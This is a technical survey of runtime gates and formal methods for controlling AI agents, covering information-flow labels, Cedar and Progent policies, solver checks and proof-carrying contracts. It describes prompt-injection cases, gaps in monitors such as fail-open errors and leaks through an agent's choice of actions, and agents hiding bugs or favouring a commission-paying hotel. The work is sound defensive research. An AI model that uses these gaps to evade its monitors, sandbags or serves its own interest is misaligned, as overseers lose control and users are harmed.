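Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then writes to an outside partner, "The meeting is at three." The message leaks nothing if the agent would have written it whatever the file contained, but it leaks information about the salary if the agent would have written "four" for a different salary. The agent's actions are identical in both cases, so whether there was a leak depends on what it would have written if the file had been different.

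*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a test on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. Its main example is noninterference, a strict form of secrecy. The original version of noninterference requires every run to have a counterpart in which the privileged users enter nothing and everyone else observes the same events. Some hyperproperties have nothing to do with secrecy, such as a limit on the mean response time across all runs. A limit on the mean within each run is an ordinary property.

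Temporal logics like the one in CaMeLoT can't express many of these requirements, because their formulas refer to one execution path at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues) proposes two logics that compare several paths at once, and an algorithm for checking their formulas. The algorithm needs a model of the system, but a gate that watches a live agent has only the current run.

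Blocking more actions than necessary may annoy users, but it never violates a safety property. It can, however, violate a secrecy policy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, where nothing determines which of the three it outputs. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that they must not depend on it. If a gate then removed all the runs except those that output the secret bit, the remaining system would always reveal the secret.

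### Labels as a substitute for secrecy

A monitor can't enforce noninterference exactly, so gates instead enforce a rule about single runs, such as "send nothing after reading a file." An agent that obeys this rule can't send anyone the contents of a file, but it also can't do most office work.

CaMeL uses a finer rule based on labels. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as an address. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. A policy function checks the labels of the arguments before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an email can change a value but not the plan.

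*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design for agents that choose each step after seeing earlier results. FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dora may read another, then only Ben and Cem may read a text that draws on both. A text that draws on any untrusted data is also untrusted. The gate can't determine which parts of the input a language model used, so it gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model was shown.

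The gate applies two main rules to tool calls. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, may proceed only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Data may enter a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

Under the first rule, a single untrusted email in the conversation would block all further payments. FIDES therefore stores such text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name, so the model can pass the email on without reading it. If the next step depends on the email's content, a separate model without tools can read it and return a yes or no, for example on whether the sender asks for a meeting. A policy may accept decisions based on that answer, because one bit leaves an attacker very little room for instructions.

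Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy. If two situations differ only in their secret data and the agent makes the same calls in both, it writes the same things to public places. This guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which calls the agent makes. For example, an agent that contacts a pharmacy only when a test result is positive reveals that result to anyone who sees the contact.

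Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because, they argue, enforcing noninterference would essentially mean banning every publicly visible write after any call that might read a secret, which is the rule the two-state automaton enforces. Their guarantee is stricter than secrecy in that it blocks harmless messages if the model had a secret in its context when it wrote them, but laxer in that it misses leaks through the agent's choices.

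CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that plans should be written in a stricter language than Python, because Python's exceptions and dynamic typing prevent strong guarantees about information flow. For example, if a step raises an exception only for some secret values, what the plan does next depends on the secret.

### What label rules cost in useful work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and never when the label rules were enforced. However, the researchers had marked as untrusted every data field that some attack in the benchmark uses, and nobody has a list of those fields in a real deployment.

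They also measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss comes from the model's errors. In the travel tasks, GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, and replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's score from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise expects CaMeL's loss to shrink as models get better at planning.

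The rest of the loss comes from the rules. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. Even a better planner can't complete these tasks without breaking the rules.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. Nikolaou and colleagues later got less favorable results when they ran the 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL blocked 26 of the tasks, and another 22 failed because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted, which better planning could fix.

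One of their sample plans shows why a gate can block harmless work. The agent reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's address and sends Bob the time of a meeting. The address comes from untrusted text, so a rule against untrusted recipients rejects the plan. If an attacker had planted a false address in the channel, the labels would be the same. The gate can't accept one plan and reject the other unless the address comes from somewhere else, such as a trusted address book or the user.

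### Harms that no rule about actions covers

A gate gives the same verdict whenever the recorded actions and facts are the same, so it can't prevent a harm that depends on something outside the record. For example, the call that sends the message "Your refund is on its way" looks the same whether the message is true or false.

Deliberate underperformance is even harder for a gate to detect. Two agents might each report three out of ten bugs, one because it found no more and the other because it is hiding the rest. The difference is that the second agent could have reported more, which no log of its actions records.

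The label rules don't assess content, so they can't detect a poor report or a harmful, manipulative letter to a permitted recipient. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. The model without tools follows the instruction, the plan runs as intended, and the user receives a blank message, all without breaking any rule about who may read what.

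Defenders of gates can reply that adding a deadline or requiring a recorded judgement turns many such requirements into safety properties. For example, "Answer the customer within 24 hours" fails at a definite moment. But Schneider showed that a monitor can't enforce a deadline in seconds by stopping the agent, because the clock keeps running. It can enforce a deadline in steps by halting the agent before the last permitted step passes, which keeps the rule unbroken but leaves the customer without an answer.

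Ligatti and colleagues classify deadlines differently, in a way that better fits the customer's interest. Under their definition, a run that ends before the agent has done its duty is a violation even if the deadline has not passed, so halting the agent doesn't enforce the rule. A deadline is useful when the gate has a worthwhile action to insert. The gate could, for example, pass the case to a human colleague after 20 hours, which would guarantee the handover but not an answer.

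Recorded judgements work better. For example, "No report goes to a client until a reviewer has approved this exact text" is a safety property, and the gate needs only one bit per report to enforce it. A gate can also check some judgements against facts. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gate that requires the agent to attach typed claims to each call, such as which records it will change and how many. The gate compares these claims with facts held on the server, denies the call if a claim contradicts a fact, and sends uncertain cases to a person. The agent's free-text reasons never count in its favour. Zhu and Wang tested the gate on 136 scenarios they wrote themselves, and it let through none of the 96 that contained a serious contradiction.

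Such a gate can check a record count because the server stores that count. It could likewise allow the message "we have sent your refund" only when the payment log contains the refund. No server stores whether a report is insightful or a letter is manipulative, so for these properties the gate can check only that someone signed off on the text. It still guarantees that no report is sent without approval, but the quality of the reports depends on the reviewer, much as the soundness of an expert's judgement remains an assumption in a formal contract. Reviewers can be careless. Anthropic's testers, for example, let through most of the clearly dangerous commands.

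A rule can limit underperformance by setting a minimum, for example that code must pass a test suite before the agent may merge it. An agent capable of better work can still stop as soon as the tests pass. Nikolaou and colleagues derive a minimum from the user's request by having a language model list the required actions. For 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the list contained exactly the right state-changing tools. A check against this list catches a plan that never sends the message the user asked for, but it accepts a plan that sends a useless message.

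## Gates that decide by rule: policy engines and solvers

Premise 3 requires the gate to reach a correct verdict in time. This is easiest when the action is a typed tool call and the gate computes the verdict without a proof from the agent.

Vendors use the phrase "formal verification" for two different checks. The first is evaluating a policy, which the gate does at each call by applying the rules to the call's actual values to compute whether to allow it. The second is analysing a policy when somebody writes or changes it, which takes a solver because it establishes something about every possible call, such as "no refund over 500 dollars gets through". Each check is of little use without the other, because a gate can correctly evaluate a badly written policy, and a proof about a policy doesn't help if the gate enforces a different one.

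According to NVIDIA, its agent sandbox OpenShell has a supervisor that runs outside the agent's workload and checks outbound requests, and a separate policy prover that verifies which permissions a policy grants.

### Evaluating one call

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call and evaluates it against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. Each policy permits or forbids calls based on who is asking, which action they want, on what resource, and under what conditions. The gateway allows a call if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does, so it refuses any call that no policy covers.

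In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user called John may process refunds, and the condition is in essence

username = "John" and amount < 500

If John's agent requests a refund of 120 dollars, both comparisons are true and the gateway allows the call. If it requests 500 dollars, the second comparison is false, no permit matches, and the gateway refuses. AWS describes this rule as "$500 or less", which would allow the 500-dollar refund that the formula refuses.

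The verdict also depends on where the values come from. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* discusses a rule that gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, but the model fills in the quantity. That is harmless if the tool ships and bills the quantity in the call. If the agent is only reporting what a customer ordered earlier, the rule can't distinguish a true number from a false one.

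The AWS gateway also hides tools. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway has the agent's identity but not the arguments of any later call. It lists a tool if the policies would permit the agent to call it in at least some circumstances, then checks each actual call separately against its full arguments. The refund tool therefore appears only in the list for John's agent.

Cedar has no loops and cannot store data, and AWS says its evaluation time is proportional to the size of the input in common cases. In tests reported in *Cedar* (2024), the language performed far better than two other open-source policy languages, OpenFGA and Rego. Because Cedar cannot store data, a rule cannot keep a running total. To enforce a daily spending limit, another trusted component has to store the total and supply it with each request.

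AWS's account of the design includes no measurement of how many attacks the gateway stops. The 99% figure in AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* is for a different product, which checks the text of a model's answers against business rules.

### Rules written for one task

A fixed policy has trouble with tools that are harmless in one task and dangerous in another. An agent needs to send email when the user says "email Alice an update", but not when the user wants a summary of unread messages, any of which may contain planted instructions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a separate policy for each task.

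In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so Progent adds permissions to read emails and post messages. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com, and the agent tries to obey it. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

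To evaluate a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool, tests the ones that forbid before the ones that allow, and blocks the call if none applies. No language model takes part in this step. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the writer of policies:

| Handling of the policy on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
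| Model writes a policy at the start, which then stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Model also updates the policy, and Progent accepts every update | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every added permission | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed, and handwritten rules stopped them all.

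The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, while the label rules of FIDES caused a much larger loss with the same model. Progent loses fewer tasks because it doesn't track where data came from, but for the same reason it misses attacks that use only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades the agent to pick the attacker's product from several valid options. On this benchmark, a gate also has fewer attacks to stop when the agent uses a newer model. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

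The rule check consists of a few comparisons. Most of the delay probably comes from writing and updating the policy, because Progent calls a language model once at the start, again after each tool call to decide whether the policy needs an update, and once more if it does.

### Comparing two policies

The model that updates the policy is exposed to the same planted instructions as the agent. Shi and colleagues withhold the tool's result from this model while it decides whether to update, but the model needs the result to write the new rules. Progent therefore treats the proposed policy as untrusted and compares it with the current one.

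Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), so it allows nothing the old one refused. Any other change is an expansion. Replacing permission to message Alice with permission to message Eve is an expansion, even though the number of permissions stays the same. Progent applies narrowings at once and holds expansions for approval, so the set of allowed calls cannot grow between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement.

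To classify a policy change, Progent turns the old and new policies for each tool into formulas that are true of exactly the arguments they allow. A policy allows arguments if at least one allowing rule applies and no forbidding rule does. Progent then uses Z3, an SMT solver, to run a containment query, which searches for arguments that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.

A pair of policies from AWS is small enough to work through by hand. The old policy gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Somebody edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Let *q* be the quantity and *L* the statement that the order includes a limited-edition product. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the policies are

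old: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*

new: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200)

The query "allowed by the new policy and not by the old" is

*q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200) ∧ ¬(*q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*)

Any solution must have *q* ≥ 50. The old policy refuses an order of that size only if it includes a limited-edition product, so *L* must be true. Given *L*, the new policy allows the order only if *q* ≤ 200. The solutions are therefore the limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, and a solver returns one of them as a counterexample. AWS's example is an order of 73 items. The edit loosened the policy, although it looks like a tightening, because it added a condition to an exception. A test with a limited-edition order of 250 items would have missed the change, because both policies refuse that order.

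The reverse query, "allowed by the old policy and not by the new", has no solution, because the old policy allows only orders without limited-edition products, and the new policy refuses an order of 50 or more only if it includes such a product. Together, the two answers show that the new policy allows everything the old one did, and more.

*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies containment queries to OpenShell, where the typical change is a running agent's request for more network access. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, after OpenShell blocks a connection, the agent can propose a rule that names a program, host, method and path. Such a rule might let GitHub's command-line tool write files to the documentation folder of one repository. The agent may add an explanation, but the developer approves or rejects only the rule. The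 prover computes what the change would add to the permissions already in force. For example, if a program can already read from GitHub with the user's credentials and the proposed rule would also let it write, the prover reports the new method.

The solver contributed less to Progent's results than the table might suggest. In the run with 1.0% successful attacks, Progent accepted every expansion automatically, so the comparison blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the rules the language model wrote. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted instructions in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its rules. The containment query prevents this only if somebody rejects the expansions it finds. Fewer attacks succeeded when Progent rejected all expansions than when it accepted them all.

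Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have few to review. That matters because people who see many permission prompts tend to approve nearly all of them, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

### Why these checks finish

Evaluation finishes because the policy is a finite list of rules and the gate computes each condition at most once. It may still be slow, because Progent's rules can match text against patterns, and common pattern-matching libraries take exponential time on a few badly chosen patterns.

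Analysis can finish despite the infinite number of possible orders because the solver checks combinations of true and false statements instead of individual orders. The discount query contains only three basic statements, *q* ≥ 50, *q* > 200 and *L*, so there are eight combinations. The formula is true only when *q* ≥ 50 and *L* are true and *q* > 200 is false. The solver then has to confirm that some whole number is at least 50 and no more than 200. If a combination instead required *q* < 50 and *q* > 200, no number would satisfy both, and the solver would discard it.

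The same method works for any formula whose basic statements compare sums of whole numbers. With *n* basic statements there are at most 2ⁿ combinations, and an algorithm can decide whether the inequalities in each one have a common solution. Containment is therefore decidable for policies of this kind, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. The number of combinations grows quickly, but solvers rule out most of them in large groups.

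Shi and colleagues' policy comparison is decidable partly because their rules can express only comparisons, membership in a list, the length of an array and text patterns, with no loops or arithmetic. They attribute decidability to the policies being symbolic, but that can't be the whole reason, since many symbolic formulas are undecidable. Cedar's designers accepted similar limits on what policies can express. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a translation into the language of SMT solvers that is sound, complete and decidable, so a solver finds a counterexample exactly when one exists. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable policy comparison as a reason for OpenShell's move to Cedar.

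A small addition to the language can remove this property. Suppose a rule caps price times quantity at 500. Checking one call against it takes a single multiplication. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide all formulas that multiply unknown whole numbers together. Limiting each number to 64 bits makes the question decidable again, because the number of possible pairs is then finite, but there are 2¹²⁸ of them and the solver may have to try them all.

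SMT solvers can return "unknown" as well as "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and programs that use them set a time limit. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a Z3-based verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which developers write rules for systems such as Kubernetes. In one example, an agent simplifies a rule that opens ports 80 and 443 in production and drops a pair of brackets. The verifier reports "Violated" and gives a counterexample in which port 443 is open outside production. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the verifier has no model of, it reports "Inconclusive". It searches nested lists only to a depth the user sets, so that the solver does not run forever, but this means it can miss a deeper counterexample.

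### Refusing when there is no answer

A gate should accept a new policy automatically only if the solver proves that the containment query has no counterexample. A programmer can easily get this wrong by writing "accept unless the solver finds a counterexample", because that code also accepts the policy when the solver runs out of time. If the gate refuses whenever it has no such proof, it stays sound but is not complete. An attacker who can construct hard formulas may halt the agent's work, but can't use them to obtain a permission.

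Google made the opposite choice for developers, so an "Inconclusive" result does not fail their automated builds. This is reasonable for a tool that people would switch off after too many false alarms. It would be dangerous in a system that deploys an agent's policy changes without review, because the agent could hide a new permission behind a custom function.

A gate also needs to refuse by default when facts are missing. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a standard that releases a high-risk action only if every required piece of evidence is valid. Evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory never counts towards permission. An approval applies to one fully specified action and supports a permit that works once. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues had 32 processes try to use the same permit simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded.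 AgentCore also refuses by default when it can't evaluate an action at all. AWS warns that the gateway denies every tool call if it lacks the access rights it needs to consult the policies.

When evaluating a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores that policy and decides using the others. This is safe for a permit, since ignoring one can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring a prohibition can allow an action that should have been refused. One of AWS's examples permits refunds under 500 dollars and forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. If a call arrived without an order date, the prohibition would fail with an error, and Cedar would allow any refund under 500 dollars, however old the order.

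AgentCore guards against such errors by validating policies against the tools' descriptions before anyone can use them, which works as long as the descriptions match the calls that arrive. A policy author can also move the time limit into the permit, so it allows only refunds under 500 dollars within 90 days of the order. A missing date then leads to a refusal.

### What a finite policy makes decidable

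Containment is decidable for Cedar policies because the language leaves out loops and restricts what a condition can express. A finite specification would not be enough, since every program is also a finite text and the best-known undecidable problems are questions about programs. Cedar's restrictions let a gate settle every question about the typed description of an action, which gives the requester, tool, amount and recipient.

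If the action is to run a program, the policy can refer only to the program's text or file name, because the description includes nothing else about it. Suppose a policy lets an agent run the command "python3 cleanup.py" and no other. The gate checks each request with a single text comparison, and a solver can prove that a proposed change to the policy allows no additional commands. Both results are correct, but the agent may have rewritten the file a minute earlier, and the new version may delete every file it can reach.

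Monotonic confinement has the same limit, because *A*(*P*) is a set of calls, not effects. A policy can shrink from a hundred permitted calls to this one and still allow anything a Python program can do. Sistla and colleagues point out that existing monitors for agents assume structured calls with known effects and explicit targets, but a shell command often has neither.

A gate can recover some of this control by working at a lower level. OpenShell's supervisor checks the network requests that a script makes while it runs, and each request again has a typed description with a host, a method and a path. The supervisor can correctly refuse a forbidden request when it arrives. But no policy language, however restricted, makes it decidable whether the script will ever make one, because that depends on the script's code.

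## Gates that check a proof supplied by the agent

A gate that cannot work out whether a script is safe can require the agent to prove that it is. Premise 3 requires the gate to reach a correct verdict in time, but the gate does not have to find the reasons itself. Finding a reason often takes far more work than checking one. To show that 8,633 is not prime, someone has to search for divisors, but anyone given the factors 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

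If the agent searches for the proof, the gate only has to check it, and it refuses any action that arrives without a valid proof. The gate's completeness then depends on the agent, because a safe action doesn't run if the agent can't find a proof for it.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, operating systems let applications install packet filters, small routines that select the network packets an application needs. A filter runs on every packet, so speed matters, and it runs fastest inside the kernel. But a faulty or malicious filter there could overwrite the kernel's memory. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the kernel accept a filter only if it came with a proof that it was safe.

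The kernel publishes a safety policy with three parts. A precondition states what will be true when the kernel calls the supplier's code. A set of rules determines what counts as a proof. A procedure turns any program into a formula that, if true, guarantees the program never makes a forbidden memory access. The supplier sends machine code and a proof of its formula. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.

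In one example, the kernel keeps a table of entries, each with a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry but may write the data word only if the tag is not 0. The program adds 1 to the data word and stores the result if the tag is not 0. The kernel works backwards through the instructions, as in Hoare's assignment rule, and derives a formula requiring that both words be readable and that the data word be writable if the tag is not 0. The precondition implies this formula.

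If an attacker deletes the instruction that tests the tag, the kernel computes a different formula, which requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. The old proof doesn't prove this formula, and no other valid proof exists, because the precondition doesn't imply the formula. Tampering can go unnoticed only if the altered program is still safe.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The policy allowed only forward jumps, so the filters had no loops and always finished.

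| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and the prover sometimes needed a programmer to supply a fact about arithmetic. The checker was about five pages of C. Once the kernel had checked a filter's proof, it ran the filter without further tests. The standard method, in which the kernel interpreted each filter and tested its memory accesses as they happened, was about ten times slower. For the TCP filter, the time saved by running without these tests exceeded the time spent checking the proof after 1,200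 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the network where Necula and Lee recorded their test data.

They saw automatic proof construction as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. A supplier can make the task easier by adding run-time checks to the program. If nobody can prove that an address always lies inside the packet, the program can compare the address with the packet's length before using it. The proof then has to cover only the case where the check succeeds, though the check makes the program slightly slower.

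### Language models as suppliers of proofs

A language model can write both the program and the proof. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and the verified language Dafny. The generated code could reach the file system only through a fixed set of functions. Each function had a precondition that enforced a safety property, for example that no path contains "..", which leads out of a directory. The only test task was to append a file name to a fixed directory. GPT-4 used about 3,350 tokens, and its code passed Dafny's verifier on the first attempt.

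Kamran and colleagues wrote the preconditions by hand. GPT-4's function met them by requiring its own caller to meet them, so the caller still had to establish that the file name was harmless. The researchers also confirmed that GPT-4's conditions did not contradict each other. If they had, no caller could have met them, and Dafny would have accepted any claim about what the function did.

A prototype of *formal confinement* puts the AI in a box and lets out only programs that come with a proof. The user writes a precondition and a postcondition in Lean. The AI returns a program in Imp, a teaching language with little more than assignments, branches and loops, and a Lean proof of the Hoare triple formed by the precondition, the program and the postcondition.

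Suppose the user wants a program that sets *z* to the larger of *x* and *y*. If the postcondition requires only *z* ≥ *x* and *z* ≥ *y*, the AI may return a program that sets *z* to any sufficiently large number, and the choice of number can carry a message. If the postcondition also requires *z* to equal *x* or *y*, each pair of inputs has only one permitted result. This applies Lampson's masking to the program's output. Lampson's other rules are easy to satisfy in a language as small as Imp, because its programs cannot call other programs. The program's text can still carry a message, since many different programs compute the same result.

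In these toy exercises, producing a proof took 1.5 to 4.2 times as much work as writing the program. This ratio can't be used to estimate the work needed for larger software.

### Checking a whole plan before it starts

The same approach works for a sequence of tool calls. Meijer describes a scheme called "generate, verify, then execute" in *Guardians of the Agents*. The agent first writes a complete plan in a restricted format, where each step names a tool, its arguments and the next step. The arguments refer to the results of earlier steps by name, because those results don't exist yet. The system verifies the plan before any step runs.

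In Meijer's example, a user asks for a summary of recent emails. The email tool's description contains a planted instruction to send the summary to an outside address, and the model adds that step to its plan. The policy forbids sending data from fetched emails to an outside address. CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for data flows, can find the path from the fetching step to the sending step, and the system rejects the plan. A monitor that checks one call at a time could also stop the message, but by then the agent would already have fetched and processed private emails. As in CaMeL, an instruction inside one of the emails can't change the plan.

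The gate can check this policy by searching the plan, so the agent doesn't have to supply a proof. Other requirements, such as deleting the files the user named and no others, need preconditions and postconditions, and sometimes loop invariants. Meijer suggests Z3 or Dafny for these. Meijer expects planning in code to improve an agent's reasoning but cites no formal measurement of its effect on useful work. Some conditions will still need checks while the plan runs.

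### One proof for each call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires no plan. The agent chooses one call at a time and attaches a proof to each. In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, so both sides sign a formal contract and a gate enforces it. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, fees included. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The gate holds the passport and a separate 300-euro fee for the agency.

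The contract describes the system by a state *s*, which here includes the money committed, the bookings, the ratings, the recipients of the passport and the time. The constraint C(*s*) must hold at every instant while the contract is active, including during a call. View(*s*) is the part of the state that the agent may see, and in this contract it leaves out the passport's contents.

Each tool has an effect model D(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which is true if a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* may pass through state *s*′. The model has to allow for failures, slow replies and changes that the call doesn't cause, such as a hotel cancelling a reservation. It must include every state that can occur, though it may also include states that never do.

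From these parts the gate forms the obligation, which is the statement the agent must prove. Write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". For a call with input *i* that the agent bases on the view *v*, the obligation is that every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*) satisfies

∃*s*′ D(*i*, *s*, *s*′)  ∧  ∀*s*′ (D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ C(*s*′))

In words, the model allows at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows satisfies the constraint. Here, an outcome is any state that may arise during the call, not only the final state.

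The obligation covers many starting states because the agent knows only what the view shows and that the constraint has held so far. It has to prove the call safe in every state that fits both. If the view omitted the total committed so far, that total could be anything up to 2,000 euros, and the agent could not prove that even a one-euro booking was safe.

### Spending the 2,000 euros

Let *b* be the total committed so far and *q* the most that a new booking may cost. The gate enters *q* in its ledger before it calls the payment provider to issue the payment. During the call the total is therefore either *b* or *b* + *q*, and the budget part of the obligation reduces to *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000.

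| Request | Committed before | Totals the model admits | Recorded rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Belvedere, night 1, up to 260 euros | 0 | 0 or 260 | None | Reject |
| Hotel Aurora, night 1, up to 900 euros | 0 | 0 or 900 | 8 | Accept |
| Hotel Aurora, night 2, up to 1,200 euros | 900 | 900 or 2,100 | 8 | Reject |

The first two requests come from the paper's sample session. The agent tries Belvedere first because that hotel pays the agency a commission. The price fits the budget, but the hotel has no rating, so the obligation is false. The agent then asks the rating expert, a model and prompt that both parties fixed at signing, and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the gate keeps the recorded answer.

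Aurora has a rating of 8. Both possible totals are within the budget, the passport stays where it is, and the model allows at least one outcome, so the obligation is true. The proof takes simple arithmetic and a few case distinctions, which Lean's automation can handle.

Now suppose the agent asks for a second night at up to 1,200 euros. The model admits a total of either 900 euros, which would satisfy the constraint, or 2,100 euros, which would violate it. The obligation is therefore false. No valid proof of it exists, however capable the agent's prover is, so the agent has to find a cheaper room.

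### Why the model must admit some outcome

A contract writer can attach preconditions to a tool by deliberately leaving cases out of the model. This is why the formula needs its first half, even though every real call has some outcome.

For example, the model of the tool that pays the agency its 300 euros covers only starting states in which the goal holds, meaning that the contract's records show three booked nights and a granted visa. If the visa is still pending, the model admits no outcome at all. The statement "every admitted outcome keeps the constraint" is then true because there is no outcome that could break it. The agent could prove this empty statement and collect the money if the first half of the formula didn't require it to prove that the goal holds.

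The clause does not guarantee that a call finishes, because the model describes states during a call, and a call that never returns also passes through such states.

### While the agent looks for a proof

Prices and balances can change while the agent searches for a proof and the gate checks it. The gate therefore keeps running its own control step, which reads the state and then waits, corrects something or closes the contract.

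Each request specifies the view it is based on and a number *n* of control steps. The proof must show that the call is safe in every active state reachable within *n* control steps from any state that fits the view. The gate runs the call only if the proof is valid, no more than *n* control steps have passed since that view, and no other call has run in between. An accepted proof authorises one call. A larger *n* gives the agent more time but makes the statement harder to prove.

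The paper illustrates the control step with a cloud computing budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 dollars, the running jobs cost up to 2 dollars a minute, and shutting them down takes up to 5 minutes. The constraint reserves the 10 dollars a shutdown could cost, so the bill plus 10 dollars must not exceed 1,000 dollars. If the constraint only required the bill to be at most 1,000 dollars, it would still hold at 999 dollars, when nobody could stop the jobs in time to stay within budget.

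If the control step waits 10 minutes at a time, it may wait only while the bill is at most 970 dollars. The bill can then reach 990 dollars during the wait, and shutting down can raise it to at most 1,000 dollars.

Suppose the agent has seen a bill of 900 dollars and wants to start another job, which would raise the rate to 3 dollars a minute. If its proof allows for three control steps, the bill may have grown to 960 dollars by the time the call runs. A shutdown at the new rate costs up to 15 dollars, which would bring the bill to 975 dollars, within the budget. The agent can therefore prove the call safe, if we ignore the time the launch itself takes.

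Before the contract starts, the gate checks a proof that the control step preserves the constraint from every active state that satisfies it. No control step could do this for the simpler constraint, so the constraint has to include the reserve. Because of this proof, a call that satisfies its obligation always leaves the control step with a safe move, so the gate doesn't have to check several calls ahead.

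### What holds for every agent

The main theorem of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is that the constraint holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The theorem assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the effect models include every state that calls can reach, that the control step has its proof, and that the gate's program runs as written. Isolation ensures that none of these assumptions depends on the agent.

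The proof is by induction on the operations. The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraint. Suppose an operation begins in such a state. If it is a control step, the proof checked at the start applies. If it is a call, the agent saw a view of some earlier state that satisfied the constraint, and only control steps have run since. The agent's proof therefore covers the present state, so every outcome in the model keeps the constraint. The model includes every state the call can reach, so the constraint holds throughout the call, even if the call never returns. The next operation begins in the state where this one ended, so the same argument applies to it.

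A second theorem covers how the contract ends. The agency receives its fee only if the goal held when the payment began, and the family cannot veto a payment that the agent has proved is due. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the control step closes the contract and refunds the fee. The gate can enforce this deadline because it can take an action of its own before time runs out. It guarantees only that the contract closes in time, whether or not the trip is booked.

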